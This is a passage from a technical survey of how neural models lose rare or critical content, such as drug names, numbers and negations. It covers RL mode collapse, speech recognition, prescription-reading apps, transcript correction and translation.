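The neural translation system handled rare words better than the older system, contrary to its reputation, but it left out more words at every level of frequency. Both systems did worse on words they had seen once in training than on words they had never seen. Many of the unseen words were names, which a system can copy piece by piece, as both did with the surname "Elabdellaoui". The neural system could also make errors that left no visible sign. It translated a sentence in which police closed in on a man ("einkesselte") as "police stabbed him". The older system left the German word in place, so a reader could see that something was missing.

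Because these figures describe finished translations, they don't separate model errors from decision errors, as the sampling experiments by Ott and colleagues did.

*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of words are lost from a model's memory. Mamba is a family of language models that compress all the preceding text into a memory of fixed size, whereas the more common transformer keeps a separate record for every token. The researchers froze a Mamba model, gave it a passage, and trained a second copy to reconstruct the passage from the first model's memory alone. They counted how often each kind of word was missing from the reconstruction.

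On news passages of 256 tokens, the models lost numbers most often. The smallest model, with 130 million parameters, lost 50.8% of them, and the largest, with 1.4 billion, lost 22.7%. Among names, they lost those of organisations most often, at 35.8% for the smallest model and 12.3% for the largest. The wrong numbers were often far off. With the smallest model, the average error on news text was 8.4 times the correct number.

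Hossain and colleagues connect these losses to rarity. Numbers made up about 5% of the words and symbols in a sample of the training data, but each distinct number occurred only 14 times on average, compared with 30 times for a noun and about 16,000 for a determiner such as "the". This correlation could also arise because a missing number is usually harder to guess from the surrounding words than a missing "the", and passages that were hard for Mamba to predict did lose more words. The second copy may also have introduced errors. A transformer that can still access every token of the input would not necessarily lose numbers in this way.

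### Label smoothing

Many translation and speech systems use a variant of maximum likelihood known as label smoothing, which is meant to prevent overconfidence. Instead of a target of 1 for the correct token, it uses 1 − ε and spreads the remaining ε evenly over all V tokens in the vocabulary. The optimum is then

p(v) = (1 − ε) × q(v) + ε/V

With a typical ε of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, a token with a true probability of 0.3 gets 0.27, and a token that never occurs gets 0.000002. If both drug names are single tokens, their probabilities become 0.63 and 0.27, so their order stays the same.

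But rare names often take several tokens, and the factor of 0.9 applies to each one. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.55 for a rare name of four tokens and 0.45 for a common name of one token. After smoothing, the rare name has 0.55 × 0.9⁴ = 0.36 and the common one 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.41, so the most probable output now contains the wrong name. Smoothing favours empty translations in the same way. The end token gets a probability of 0.000002 at the start of every output, even if the training data contain no empty translation, and a translation of 125 tokens gets at most 0.9¹²⁵, which is about the same. These figures are for a model that reaches the optimum.

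### Reinforcement learning and the reference model

In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a reward function R(y) scores them, and the training procedure raises the probability of those with high scores. The scores may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point, the reference model p_ref. Training then tries to maximise

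average reward − β × KL(p‖p_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The distributions inside the KL term have changed places. This is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the outputs of the model in training, so an output that the model no longer produces adds nothing to it. If a model gives the common drug name all the probability, its forward KL divergence from the true 70/30 split is infinite, but its reverse KL divergence is only ln(1/0.7) = 0.36.

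GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known optimum of this objective:

p*(y) is proportional to p_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose the reference model gives a common answer 90% of the time and a rare one 10%, and the common answer earns 0.1 more reward. With β at 0.05, the odds in favour of the common answer grow by a factor of exp(0.1/0.05) ≈ 7.4, and the rare answer's probability falls to about 1.5%.

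| Reward advantage of the common answer | β | Share of the rare answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0005% |
| 0 | any | 10% |
| −0.1 | 0.05 | 45% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used β, and at that value the same gap multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum never reduces any output's probability to exactly zero. The paper presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, but the guarantee is weak if the remaining probability can be one in 10⁴³.

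The last row of the table shows that reinforcement learning can also make a rare answer more probable. Rewarding familiar, fluent text would lower the probability of an unusual drug name, while rewarding names that match the recording would raise it.

### The dispute over mode collapse

After such training, models often concentrate their probability on a few outputs at the expense of other valid ones, which is called mode collapse. Many papers attribute this to the reverse KL divergence. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2026) argues that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises this divergence and therefore concentrates on some parts of the target distribution while neglecting others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) makes the same argument about GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard algorithm that samples a group of answers to each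 question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. According to the paper, the penalty for moving away from the reference model does not prevent the collapse, because the model can still settle on one of several high-scoring answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that minimising the reverse KL divergence makes a language model lose rare content. A language model is flexible enough to represent a distribution with two humps, so both the reverse and the forward divergence are lowest when the model matches the target distribution. The choice matters when fitting a single bell curve to such data, where minimising the reverse divergence puts the curve on one hump and minimising the forward divergence stretches it over both. They attribute the loss instead to the target distribution, which depends on the rewards and on β, the weight on the KL penalty. A small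 β turns slight differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. When two answers earn equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, so a correct answer that was rare stays rare.

They also argue that using forward KL as the penalty doesn't help much. The optimum then becomes p(y) = β p_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example above, the rare answer ends up with a probability of 3.4%, compared with 1.5% under reverse KL. With β at 0.001, it ends up with 0.1%, compared with practically zero. The rare answer loses most of its probability under either penalty.

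The argument also assumes that the model can reach its target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when it can't. One version of a model might give varied answers, 98% of them valid, while another repeats a single answer and is valid 99% of the time. With β at 0.001, the extra 0.01 of reward offsets the penalty for 0.01/0.001 = 10 units of KL divergence, enough to put all the probability on one answer that the reference model gave only a 1 in 22,000 chance.

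An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, who rewarded a three-billion-parameter Qwen model equally for writing "1" or "2", points to a further gap in the theory. By their formula, the odds between the two numbers should not have changed. Yet in all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up writing only one of them, usually "1", which it had favoured at the start. Unless the model almost always wrote "1" before training, something in the training process must have pushed it past the optimum.

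Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism that would do this. Training on average reward multiplies each outcome's reward by its current probability, so frequent outcomes receive larger updates. For two outcomes i and j, they derive

rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is the outcome's reward minus the current average. Suppose a common correct answer has probability 0.45, a rare correct answer 0.05 and a wrong answer 0.5, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Both correct answers have an a of 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.225 − 0.025 = 0.2 and the common answer pulls ahead. By the time the wrong answer is down to 1%, the rare correct one has fallen from 5% to about 1.2%, although it earned the same reward throughout. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective it would have risen to nearly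 10%.

A KL penalty changes the objective and pulls the odds back towards those of the reference model, though only weakly when its coefficient, β, is very small. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the collapse inevitable whatever the regularisation.

Chance can make an answer rare even if it starts out as probable as the alternatives. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated training with two equally rewarded groups of answers and 8, 16 or 32 samples per update. One group gradually displaced the other, more so with fewer samples. An answer with a probability of 10% is missing from 19% of batches of 16, and one with a probability of 1.5% from 79%. When an answer is missing, the update can only raise the probability of other answers. In 832 of 900 simulated runs, one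 group became so improbable that batches contained less than one example of it on average, and only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates.

Reverse KL can't be the whole explanation, because collapse also occurs without reinforcement learning. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen and Llama models write stories before and after instruction tuning. As model size increased, the stories became more varied for the untuned models but less varied for the tuned ones. When the group ran its own supervised fine-tuning, which is maximum-likelihood training on example answers, using more examples reduced variety further. Forward KL explains this well, since the model learns to reproduce the frequencies in its latest training data, and those data cover a narrow range.

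### What the remedies achieved

GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, raises the reward of good answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. In the 90/10 example with equal rewards and β at 0.05, the rare answer would get a bonus of 0.05 × ln 9 = 0.11, which would make the two answers equally probable. With MARA, many runs of the "1" or "2" task produced both numbers about equally often. With a small chat model, MARA raised the average number of distinct answers from 3.96 under GRPO to between 4.14 and 4.62, but a measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

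Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group. On three sets of puzzles with many valid solutions, this raised the share of solutions that the model could find from 16% to 44%, from 32% to 90% and from 9.5% to 61%. The method requires a way to tell when two outputs are the same outcome. The results also varied a good deal with group size, and with groups of four, the model found only 18% of the solutions in the first set.

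Training a model to match a whole distribution produced smaller gains. The method in *Beyond Mode Collapse* gives every sampled answer a target probability based on its reward, so it does not help answers that are never sampled. On hard optimisation problems, its solutions reached 43.9% of the best attainable quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. When the problems included images, the figures were 43.1% and 38.4%.

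Li, Galhotra and Cardie address that problem by storing varied correct solutions from the original model and training on them again when their probability drops. With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, their method averaged 41.2% accuracy on six maths tests, compared with 37.9% for GRPO. After training, at most 4% of the original model's correct solutions had lost at least 90% of their probability. The study also shows that a diversity score can be misleading. On a smaller model, one rival method produced by far the most varied equations, but its accuracy fell from 20.9% before training to 5.3%.

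Springer and colleagues labeled documents with their topics during pretraining and kept later training from changing how often the model chose each topic. This reduced the loss of diversity by up to a factor of six, but the method has to begin with pretraining, so it can't repair an existing model.

More diversity is not always better. Wang and colleagues found that a KL penalty preserved diversity but lowered accuracy somewhat. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse than with forward KL in a maths test of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept the answers more random than the task required.

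### Lost diversity and lost critical items

Losing diversity among valid answers does not make an output wrong, but losing a critical item, such as the correct drug name in a transcript, does. A model that always solves an equation the same way still gives a correct solution. When only one answer is right, training should concentrate the probability on it. A recogniser that gave every plausible drug name equal probability, as MARA does with good answers, would be less accurate.

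None of these studies of mode collapse counted drug names, doses or negations before and after training, so they don't show that mode collapse causes such losses. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence. They describe a frequent pattern in which reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to be right at least once in several. Some correct answers that the model used to give occasionally must have become much rarer. If this happened to a critical item, a decision error would become a model error.

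Rare facts might survive reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning takes probability away from what the model had already learned in order to cover the new examples, while reinforcement learning can adjust the answers that the model samples and leave the rest alone.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) reports the closest thing to a failure that users would notice. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to take one side on questions of cultural values, such as whether individual choice matters more than loyalty to the group. With more training, the models increasingly gave the trained answer even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other side. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which of two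 answers expressed the requested view; few were refusals. Training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability.

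## Drug names and other rare terms in speech and prescription reading

A speech recogniser or a prescription reader has a recording or a photograph as direct evidence of the correct text. Clear evidence can outweigh the low probability that training gives to a rare name. When the speaker mumbles or the handwriting is poor, the output depends more on which names are common in the training data.

### Why a weak signal favours the common name

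Older speech recognisers combined two models. One estimated how probable the sound x was if the speaker had said the words y, and the other estimated how probable those words were in the first place. Bayes' rule puts the two together:

p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) × p(y)

Suppose two drug names sound alike, and doctors dictate the common one 50 times as often as the rare one. When a doctor says the rare name, the probability of that name depends on how much better it fits the sound than the common name does.

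| Recording | Fit of the rare name compared with the common one | Probability of the rare name |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 200 times better | 80% |
| Muffled | 5 times better | 9% |
| Inaudible | equally good | 2% |

The 80% is 200/(200 + 50). In the muffled recording, the sound still favours the rare name by a factor of 5, but experience favours the common name by a factor of 50, so MAP decoding writes the common name.

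Whisper and many other recent recognisers use a single network that computes p(y | x) directly. The network predicts each token from the sound and the earlier tokens, so it also learns which words are common. *Beyond WER* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a Turkish speaker said "Silahlar" (weapons) and Whisper wrote "Selamun Aleykum", a common greeting. The paper's record of the most probable tokens at each step suggests a decision error. The correct first piece, "Sil", was the most probable token at its step, but beam search chose "S", presumably because the greeting scored higher as a whole.

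Broken-off words may have a similar effect. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) suggests that they provide so little acoustic evidence that the recogniser relies more on the surrounding words. According to *PMF-CEC* (2025), recognisers typically transcribe a rare word as a more common word that sounds similar.

Speech recognisers get rare words wrong much more often than common ones. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026), one recogniser missed 1.5% of common words in audiobook recordings, 8.9% of rare ones and 32.9% of very rare ones. Two others missed nearly as many of the very rare words. All three missed the same 21.6% of these words, so about a third of those the first one missed were recognised by at least one of the others. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that a recogniser got 58.8% of the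 rarest words wrong. Those words made up only 1% of the text, so they added about 0.6 percentage points to the word error rate. Neither result shows how much probability the recognisers gave the missed words, so the misses could be model errors or decision errors.

### Error rates on medical terms and names

In September 2026 Behling released MedWER, a scoring tool that counts errors on medical terms separately. It identifies those terms from a fixed list of 19,373. The drug names come from two Canadian databases, and the diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury come from the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. Earlier measures of this kind mostly relied on a language model or a commercial service to decide which words were medical, so scores could change when that software changed.

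The tool first converts both texts to a standard form, so that "five hundred" and "500" match. It then deletes every word that is not part of a listed term, joins each multi-word term into a single unit, and computes the WER of what remains. Suppose a doctor says "She has asthma and takes insulin glargine", and the transcript has "insulin lispro". The ordinary WER is one error in seven words, or 14%. MedWER compares "asthma, insulin_glargine" with "asthma, insulin_lispro", which gives one error in two terms, or 50%.

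Behling tested three small speech recognisers with greedy decoding. Moonshine and Whisper are general-purpose, while MedASR was built for doctors' dictation. The two test sets were Eka, which has accented English speech full of drug names, and PriMock57, which has mock GP consultations.

| Recogniser | Eka: WER | Eka: medical terms | PriMock57: WER | PriMock57: medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
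| Moonshine base | 22.3% | 30.6% | 20.2% | 25.2% |
| Whisper base.en | 23.0% | 30.8% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| MedASR | 17.9% | 18.6% | 42.8% | 24.5% |

The general-purpose models did worse on medical terms than on words overall, by about eight points on Eka and four to five on PriMock57. MedASR had almost no gap on Eka. On PriMock57, its WER was more than twice that of the other two models, so a clinic that compared only WER would have ruled it out, even though its error rate on medical terms was about the same as theirs.

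The size of the gap depends on what counts as a medical term. Whisper's error rate on Eka's medical terms rose from 30.8% to 39.2% when Behling used a separate program, instead of the list, to identify drugs and diseases. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) found lower error rates on medical concepts than on all words in two sets of consultations, one of them PriMock57, but it tested other recognisers and chose its terms differently.

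MedWER also leaves out some critical items. Every entry on its list must contain a letter, so bare numbers don't count. A transcript that changes 4 mg to 40 mg or omits a "not" can still get a perfect medical score. The list has no laboratory tests or bacteria of its own, but it includes everyday words such as "water" and "pain".

The gap is smaller and less certain for ordinary names. *Beyond Word Error Rate*, published in November 2026, tested eleven dictation systems on 106 messages read by one speaker, with names such as "Maria" and "Notion". Every system wrote names correctly less often than other words. Deepgram had the largest gap, with 81.4% of names correct compared with 91.1% of other words. Five other systems had gaps of 4.8 to 6.5 points, but only Deepgram's remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Because names were 183 of the 10,776 words,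 even Deepgram's gap added only about 0.2 points to its WER.

Much of the gap came from messages that the speaker whispered or recorded next to a fan. No system had a clear gap on messages from a quiet room. The gaps for Whisper and Qwen fell from 6.5 points to under 2, while Deepgram's was still 6.4 points, with a margin of error that just included zero. This fits the explanation above, that systems tend to output common words when the signal is weak. The evidence is only suggestive, because each condition used different messages and the quiet ones contained just 123 name words. The names were also far more familiar than most drug names.

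### Misreadings of handwritten prescriptions

Software that reads prescriptions has the same problem with handwriting. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (Abdullah and Mamun, 2026) describes an Android app for rural clinics in Bangladesh that photographs a prescription, reads each medicine line and looks up known interactions between the drugs. Abdullah and Mamun first tried a general-purpose text recogniser, which read "Napa Extend", a paracetamol product, as "e. Nopa Euknd".

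They replaced it with a reader that can only return one of 27,880 registered brands. A neural network estimates the probability of each character along the line, and the app uses these estimates to score brand names and pick the best. On a benchmark of 780 handwritten words, the final version's best guess had the right ingredient 63.7% of the time. Matching the general recogniser's text to the nearest brand had given the right ingredient 30.0% of the time.

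Many brands contain the same drug, so a reading can split its probability among several correct answers, like the six warfarin warnings. To measure the app's confidence, Abdullah and Mamun therefore add up the probabilities of all brands with the same ingredients. With an earlier version of the reader, this raised the share of words that the app accepted correctly from 22.9% to 26.8%, while wrong acceptances stayed at 2.1%. The final app accepts a reading when this sum is at least 0.995, asks the user about slightly less certain readings, and leaves the rest for a manual check.

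The app accepted the correct ingredient for 36.0% of 89 lines from real prescriptions and a wrong ingredient for two lines. It confidently misread a line for Napa syrup as a morphine solution, which led to three false warnings about interactions with morphine.

Limiting the system to a fixed list of registered brands makes such errors harder to notice, because every misreading is then the name of a real drug, whereas nobody would dispense "Nopa Euknd". The system's confidence only reflects how well a brand fits compared with the others on the list, so it can be close to 1 even when none of them fits the handwriting well. In the test photographs, 26% of the readable medicine lines named a brand that was not on the list.

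Training on a brand name made the app better at recognising it, but also more likely to misread similar handwriting as that name. For brands in its training data, the app accepted 52.1% of the benchmark words correctly and 7.6% wrongly, compared with 33.8% and 1.8% for other brands.

### Where a prescription reader loses medicines

Parts of a system other than the language model can also cause a wrong or missing drug name. Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, traced each loss in another phone app. The app converts a photograph to text and rejects it if the average confidence is too low. A small language model with 270 million parameters then picks out the medicines, and fixed rules check them. Jayaraman took 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions, which together showed 76 medicines.

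| What happened to the medicine | Typed | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| The app rejected the photograph | 0 | 30 |
| The name was missing from the recognised text | 3 | 13 |
| The language model picked out other words | 22 | 2 |
| The rules removed a correct name | 0 | 0 |
| The app found it | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 45 |

Only two of the 45 handwritten medicine names reached the language model in readable form, so no decoding rule could have recovered the other 43. The main cause was a programming error. The app cropped each line of text with an upright rectangle, which contained mostly blank paper when the handwriting sloped.

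On typed prescriptions, the model usually chose a clinic name, a piece of advice or a word like "Cap." instead of the drug. The decoding rule contributed to this because it included a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Switching off the penalty raised the number of medicines found from 6 to 13. Jayaraman suspects, but did not test, that the penalty also treated tokens in the prescription text as having already appeared, which made the model less likely to copy drug names from it.

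The most useful rule was a name check, which keeps a medicine only if its name appears in the recognised text on a line that also has a dose or a form such as "tablet". Together, the rules and the confidence threshold reduced the number of proposed medicines that were not on the prescription from 45 to one. The app found the same six correct medicines with and without them.

The check became stricter than intended once the text recognition improved. In two photographs the model correctly wrote "Nitrofurantoin", an antibiotic, but the recognised text had "Nitrofurantonin", so the check removed the right answer. Another rule replaced the model's numbers with those printed near the drug name. Across three variants of the app, this rule caused seven of the eight wrong frequencies or durations on correctly named drugs. In one case it changed atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, from once to twice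 a day by taking the number from the nearby metformin line.

Jayaraman then fixed the cropping, limited the number rule to each drug's own line, and replaced the language model with a two-billion-parameter model that can also read the image. The share of medicines found rose from 8% to 67%, with no invented ones, but each photograph took about a minute instead of 12 seconds. The confidence threshold caused 21 of the 25 remaining losses on handwriting. Confidence is averaged over every character on the page, so one garbled drug line hardly affects it, just as one wrong drug name hardly affects WER. These results come from one person's handwriting and from documents that Jayaraman also used to design the changes.

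### Contextual biasing

A list of likely terms can also influence a speech recogniser without restricting it. This is contextual biasing. The user supplies names, products or drugs that may come up, and the decoder adds a bonus to the score of any output that contains them:

score(y) = log p(y | x) + λ × (number of listed terms in y)

In the first Rapamune example, "Verapamil 4 mg" had a probability of 0.380 and "Rapamune 4 mg" had 0.342. If only Rapamune is on the list, any λ above ln(0.380/0.342) = 0.105 ranks the correct transcript first. If a model error had reduced the correct transcript's probability to 0.001, λ would have to exceed ln(0.380/0.001) = 5.9.

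Such a large bonus is dangerous. With λ at 6, the decoder multiplies the relative probability of every transcript containing "Rapamune" by e⁶, or about 400. When another doctor clearly says "Verapamil" and the model gives it a probability of 0.90, the decoder will still write "Rapamune" if that name has a probability above 0.0022. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) calls the false insertion of listed terms over-biasing, and mentions that Google warns users of its speech service about this trade-off in its documentation.

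A complete list of drugs would not help with this pair either, because both names would get the same bonus and their order would stay the same. A list of the patient's current medicines would separate them, but it would favour the old drug on the day the doctor switches to a new one with a similar name.

*TurboBias 2.0* (Bataev, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a decoder applies the bonus during the search. The software splits each listed phrase into tokens and stores the phrases as paths through a graph. As the decoder extends a partial output, the software follows the matching paths and raises the scores of tokens that start or continue a phrase. If the next token breaks the match, such systems normally subtract the bonus they had added.

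The timing of the bonus matters because beam search may drop a rare name after its first token, before the name can receive a bonus for the whole phrase. Bataev and colleagues therefore spread the bonus over the characters of a token. An early bonus can help beam search, but a late one is safer for greedy decoding, which cannot go back and remove a wrong word.

They tested the method on clips from company earnings calls, using lists of people, companies and products. Recall is the share of the listed terms the speaker said that appear in the transcript. Precision is the share of the listed terms in the transcript that the speaker said. The results below are for beam search.

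| Phrase list | Recall | Precision | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 92.7% | 14.0% |
| Terms from all calls | 74.8% | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Terms from the same call | 83.0% | 92.4% | 12.6% |
| Only terms spoken in the clip | 87.0% | 95.8% | 12.2% |

The recogniser missed almost half of the terms when it had no list and 17% when it had a list for the right call. The longest list brought the smallest gain in recall and lowered precision the most. The last row shows the best case, since nobody knows in advance which terms a clip contains. Capitalisation also affected recall. With a simpler version of the method, a lower-case list of all terms gave only 60.3%, because the recogniser uses different tokens for "Nasdaq" and "nasdaq".

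A version for live transcription reached an F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 71.1 on three hours of medical speech with drug names such as linezolid and quinapril, compared with 81.7 on the earnings calls. It therefore still transcribed many medical terms incorrectly with the list switched on.

Other studies also favour short, selective lists. *TurboBias* (2025), the predecessor of this method, removed two-letter phrases from one of its lists because they caused false matches. *Massive Open-Vocabulary Keyword Spotting* (2026) points out that clinical vocabularies are far too large to use whole, and proposes first searching the audio for terms likely to be in it.

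Recognisers that contain a large language model can take the list in their instructions instead. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) reports that, with a list of 100 words, such a model made fewer errors on the listed words, but there were signs that it sometimes did worse on the rest.

Speech recognisers still get some words on the list wrong, often because the spelling doesn't match the pronunciation. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) adds the recogniser's usual misspellings to the list, each linked to the correct word. This method led to 22% to 34% fewer errors on listed words than correcting the same misspellings afterwards by search and replace.

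### Correcting a transcript with a language model

Many products leave the recogniser's search unchanged and use a general language model to correct the finished transcript. This model may cover drug names that the recogniser doesn't. But if it receives only the text and not the audio, it can assess each word only by how well it fits the context, so a correct but unusual term can look like an error.

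Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, measured both effects by splitting the change in WER into three parts, each as a share of the words in the correct transcript:

reduction in WER = words repaired − words damaged + extra words removed

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed recordings and then corrected its own drafts. When it corrected them without the audio, it introduced errors into 12.8% of the entirely correct drafts for medical dictation, 16.3% for Russian audiobooks, and 31.9% for computer-generated Russian speech. With the audio, the rates were between 1.0% and 2.6%. The difference did not show up in the word error rate for medical dictation, which correction lowered by 0.9 points without the audio and 0.8 points with it.

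Four examples from the medical recordings show how much the results varied. In the first two, Gemini corrected its own draft, and in the last two it corrected Whisper's transcript.

| Speaker said | Transcript | Corrected without audio | Corrected with audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss of hair | loss of hair | loss of hearing | loss of hair |
| Forxiga | forxa | forxiga | forxa |
| oxiconazole | oxyconosol | oxycontin | oxiconazole |
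| seizure | see you soon | see you soon | seizure |

The third correction replaced the misspelt name of an antifungal drug with OxyContin, a brand of the opioid oxycodone. WER doesn't change, because one wrong word replaced another, but a reader might have recognised "oxyconosol" as a mistake. The opposite happened in the second row, where the text-only version restored the name of a diabetes drug and the version with audio left it wrong.

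Kudryavtsev and colleagues also counted specialist terms in transcripts of the computer-generated speech. Text-only correction of Gemini's own drafts reduced the share of terms present from 69.0% to 66.1%, but it raised the share in another recogniser's transcripts from 65.5% to 67.5%. The versions with and without audio used different instructions, so the audio may not explain the whole difference between their results. Voxtral, an open model that rarely changed anything, did not show the same pattern.

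Asking for more readable text can also introduce errors. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *AI_LectureNote*, rewrote transcripts of four medical lectures, given in Korean with English terms, as study notes. The rewriting raised the share of medical terms spelled in English from 39% to 71%. But it also changed "hypercalcemia" (too much calcium in the blood) to "hypercalciuria" (too much in the urine) and added ibuprofen to a passage that had not mentioned it.

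Among 101 sentences in which a direction mattered, such as high or low potassium, rewriting increased the number with a wrong or missing direction from 7 to 11. It also repaired some errors, for example restoring "Inhalation" where the recogniser had written "Annihilation". One of the developers labelled all the sentences, with no second rater.

Restricting how a language model corrects transcripts makes a large difference to accuracy. In an experiment from *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025), DeepSeek-V2 corrected Chinese transcripts without restrictions, and the character error rate rose from 5.06% to 53.10%, mostly because the model added text. The share of correct nouns fell from 79.3% to 55.1%. When the system first looked for likely errors, corrected them in several steps and verified the answer, the character error rate was 4.69% and 81.1% of nouns were correct.

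A corrector also needs some evidence of the right word. *DeRAGEC* (2025) explains that language models cannot reliably restore a name missing from all the candidate transcripts, and that looking up possible names in a database helps but also brings in irrelevant ones. *RECOVER* (Kumar and Sachdeva, 2026) combined several candidate transcripts with such a database and used fixed rules to reject unsuitable edits. This raised the recall of names and specialist terms by up to 14 percentage points without raising the overall WER. Using several candidates, as minimum Bayes risk decoding also does, can recover a name that was ranked second.

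Correctors trained for the task have done better than general models that only follow instructions. The corrector in *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* removed about the same proportion of errors on common, medium and rare words. In *MedSpeak*, Song, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on transcripts of spoken medical exam questions, together with a database that links medical terms by meaning and by sound. Training lowered the word error rate from 7.72% to 3.58% without the database and to 2.99% with it.

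The recordings used a computer voice. The corrector also received the multiple-choice answers, which could contain some of the terms it had to restore. Song and colleagues report an overall word error rate but not a separate one for medical terms, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting drug names and diagnoses.

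## Negation in translation and question answering

Rarity makes drug names easy to lose, but it can't explain the loss of "not", which is one of the most common words in English. "Not" is easy to lose because it is short, sometimes just the "n't" at the end of a verb, and the sentence usually stays grammatical without it, even though the meaning is reversed. The negated statement is also often the less expected one, so what the model learned from its training text may make the version without "not" more probable.

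How much losing a negation matters depends on the task. In translation, a negation in the source needs a counterpart in the output. In question answering, the negation has to change the answer, so the model may have to reject the most familiar one.

### Negation errors in early neural translation

*It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos et al., 2020) compared human ratings of sentences with and without negation for the best system in each of 17 translation directions from an annual translation competition. In some directions, the rating for negated sentences was more than 60% below the system's overall rating. These percentages can exaggerate the difference, because ratings are measured from each rater's own average and can be close to zero. The best Turkish–English system fell from 0.045 overall to 0.014 on negated sentences, a drop of 69% but a tiny difference in quality. The fall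 from 0.277 to 0.094 for English–Turkish is more serious. Negated sentences from Finnish, Chinese and Kazakh scored above the overall rating.

The researchers also read the translations into English for five languages and counted serious errors in the negation itself.

| Source language | Negated sentences | With a negation error |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 460 | 17.2% |
| Lithuanian | 164 | 11.0% |
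| Russian | 218 | 8.3% |
| German | 281 | 7.5% |
| Finnish | 185 | 2.7% |

Turkish puts the negation inside the verb, like the syllable "ma" in "unutmadım" (I did not forget). Finnish uses a separate negative verb, which is much easier to spot. In one Turkish example, the advice not to run for office if you can't take criticism from voters was translated as "if you can't take criticism from voters, you're a candidate for state duty".

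Average scores could hide such errors because only 9.6% to 20% of the test sentences contained a negation, compared with 23% to 30% of sentences in reviews, books and conversations. One Russian–English system ranked sixth of 13 overall but last on negated sentences.

In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) manually checked translations between English and German and between English and Chinese. The models translated the negation correctly in 91.7% to 95.7% of cases, depending on the direction. In three of the four directions, the most common error was leaving out the negation. A Chinese sentence that began "Unhappily, Murillo heard of" was translated as "fortunately, Murillo knew that".

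A second test measured the model alone, without search. Tang and colleagues took human translations, deleted the negation from a copy of each, and computed the probability of both versions. Their English–Chinese model gave the human translation the higher probability in 92.1% of 2,005 pairs. When the copy had an added negation instead, it did so in 99.0% of 3,062 pairs.

In about 8% of the first set, the model scored the text without the negation above the correct one, so a better search for the most probable output would not have helped. Raw scores favour shorter texts, which may explain part of the difference between the two figures. The test only compares the two versions' scores, so some of these cases could still be decision errors.

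Tang and colleagues estimated how much information flowed from the source negation to the part of the network that writes the translation, and found almost no relationship between this flow and whether the translation kept the negation. The training data offered a more plausible explanation for the lost negations. In about 17.4% of the Chinese–English sentence pairs, only one side contained a negation word, as happens when a translator writes "expensive" for "not cheap". A model trained on such pairs learns that a negation in the source often has no visible counterpart, and it may then drop one without rephrasing the rest. The percentage is rough because the word list used to find negations misclassified 30 of 100 pairs that the researchers checked by hand. For example, the Chinese for "South Africa" contains a character that can mean "not".

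### Translation with current language models

By October 2026, error rates were normally much smaller, at least for simple sentences. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with one to twelve billion parameters. The models translated short sentences such as "He is not happy with the price" from English into Vietnamese, and from Vietnamese, French and Chinese into English. Each model kept the negation in 96 to 100 of 100 negated sentences when translating from English, French or Vietnamese, and in 89 to 97 when translating from Chinese.

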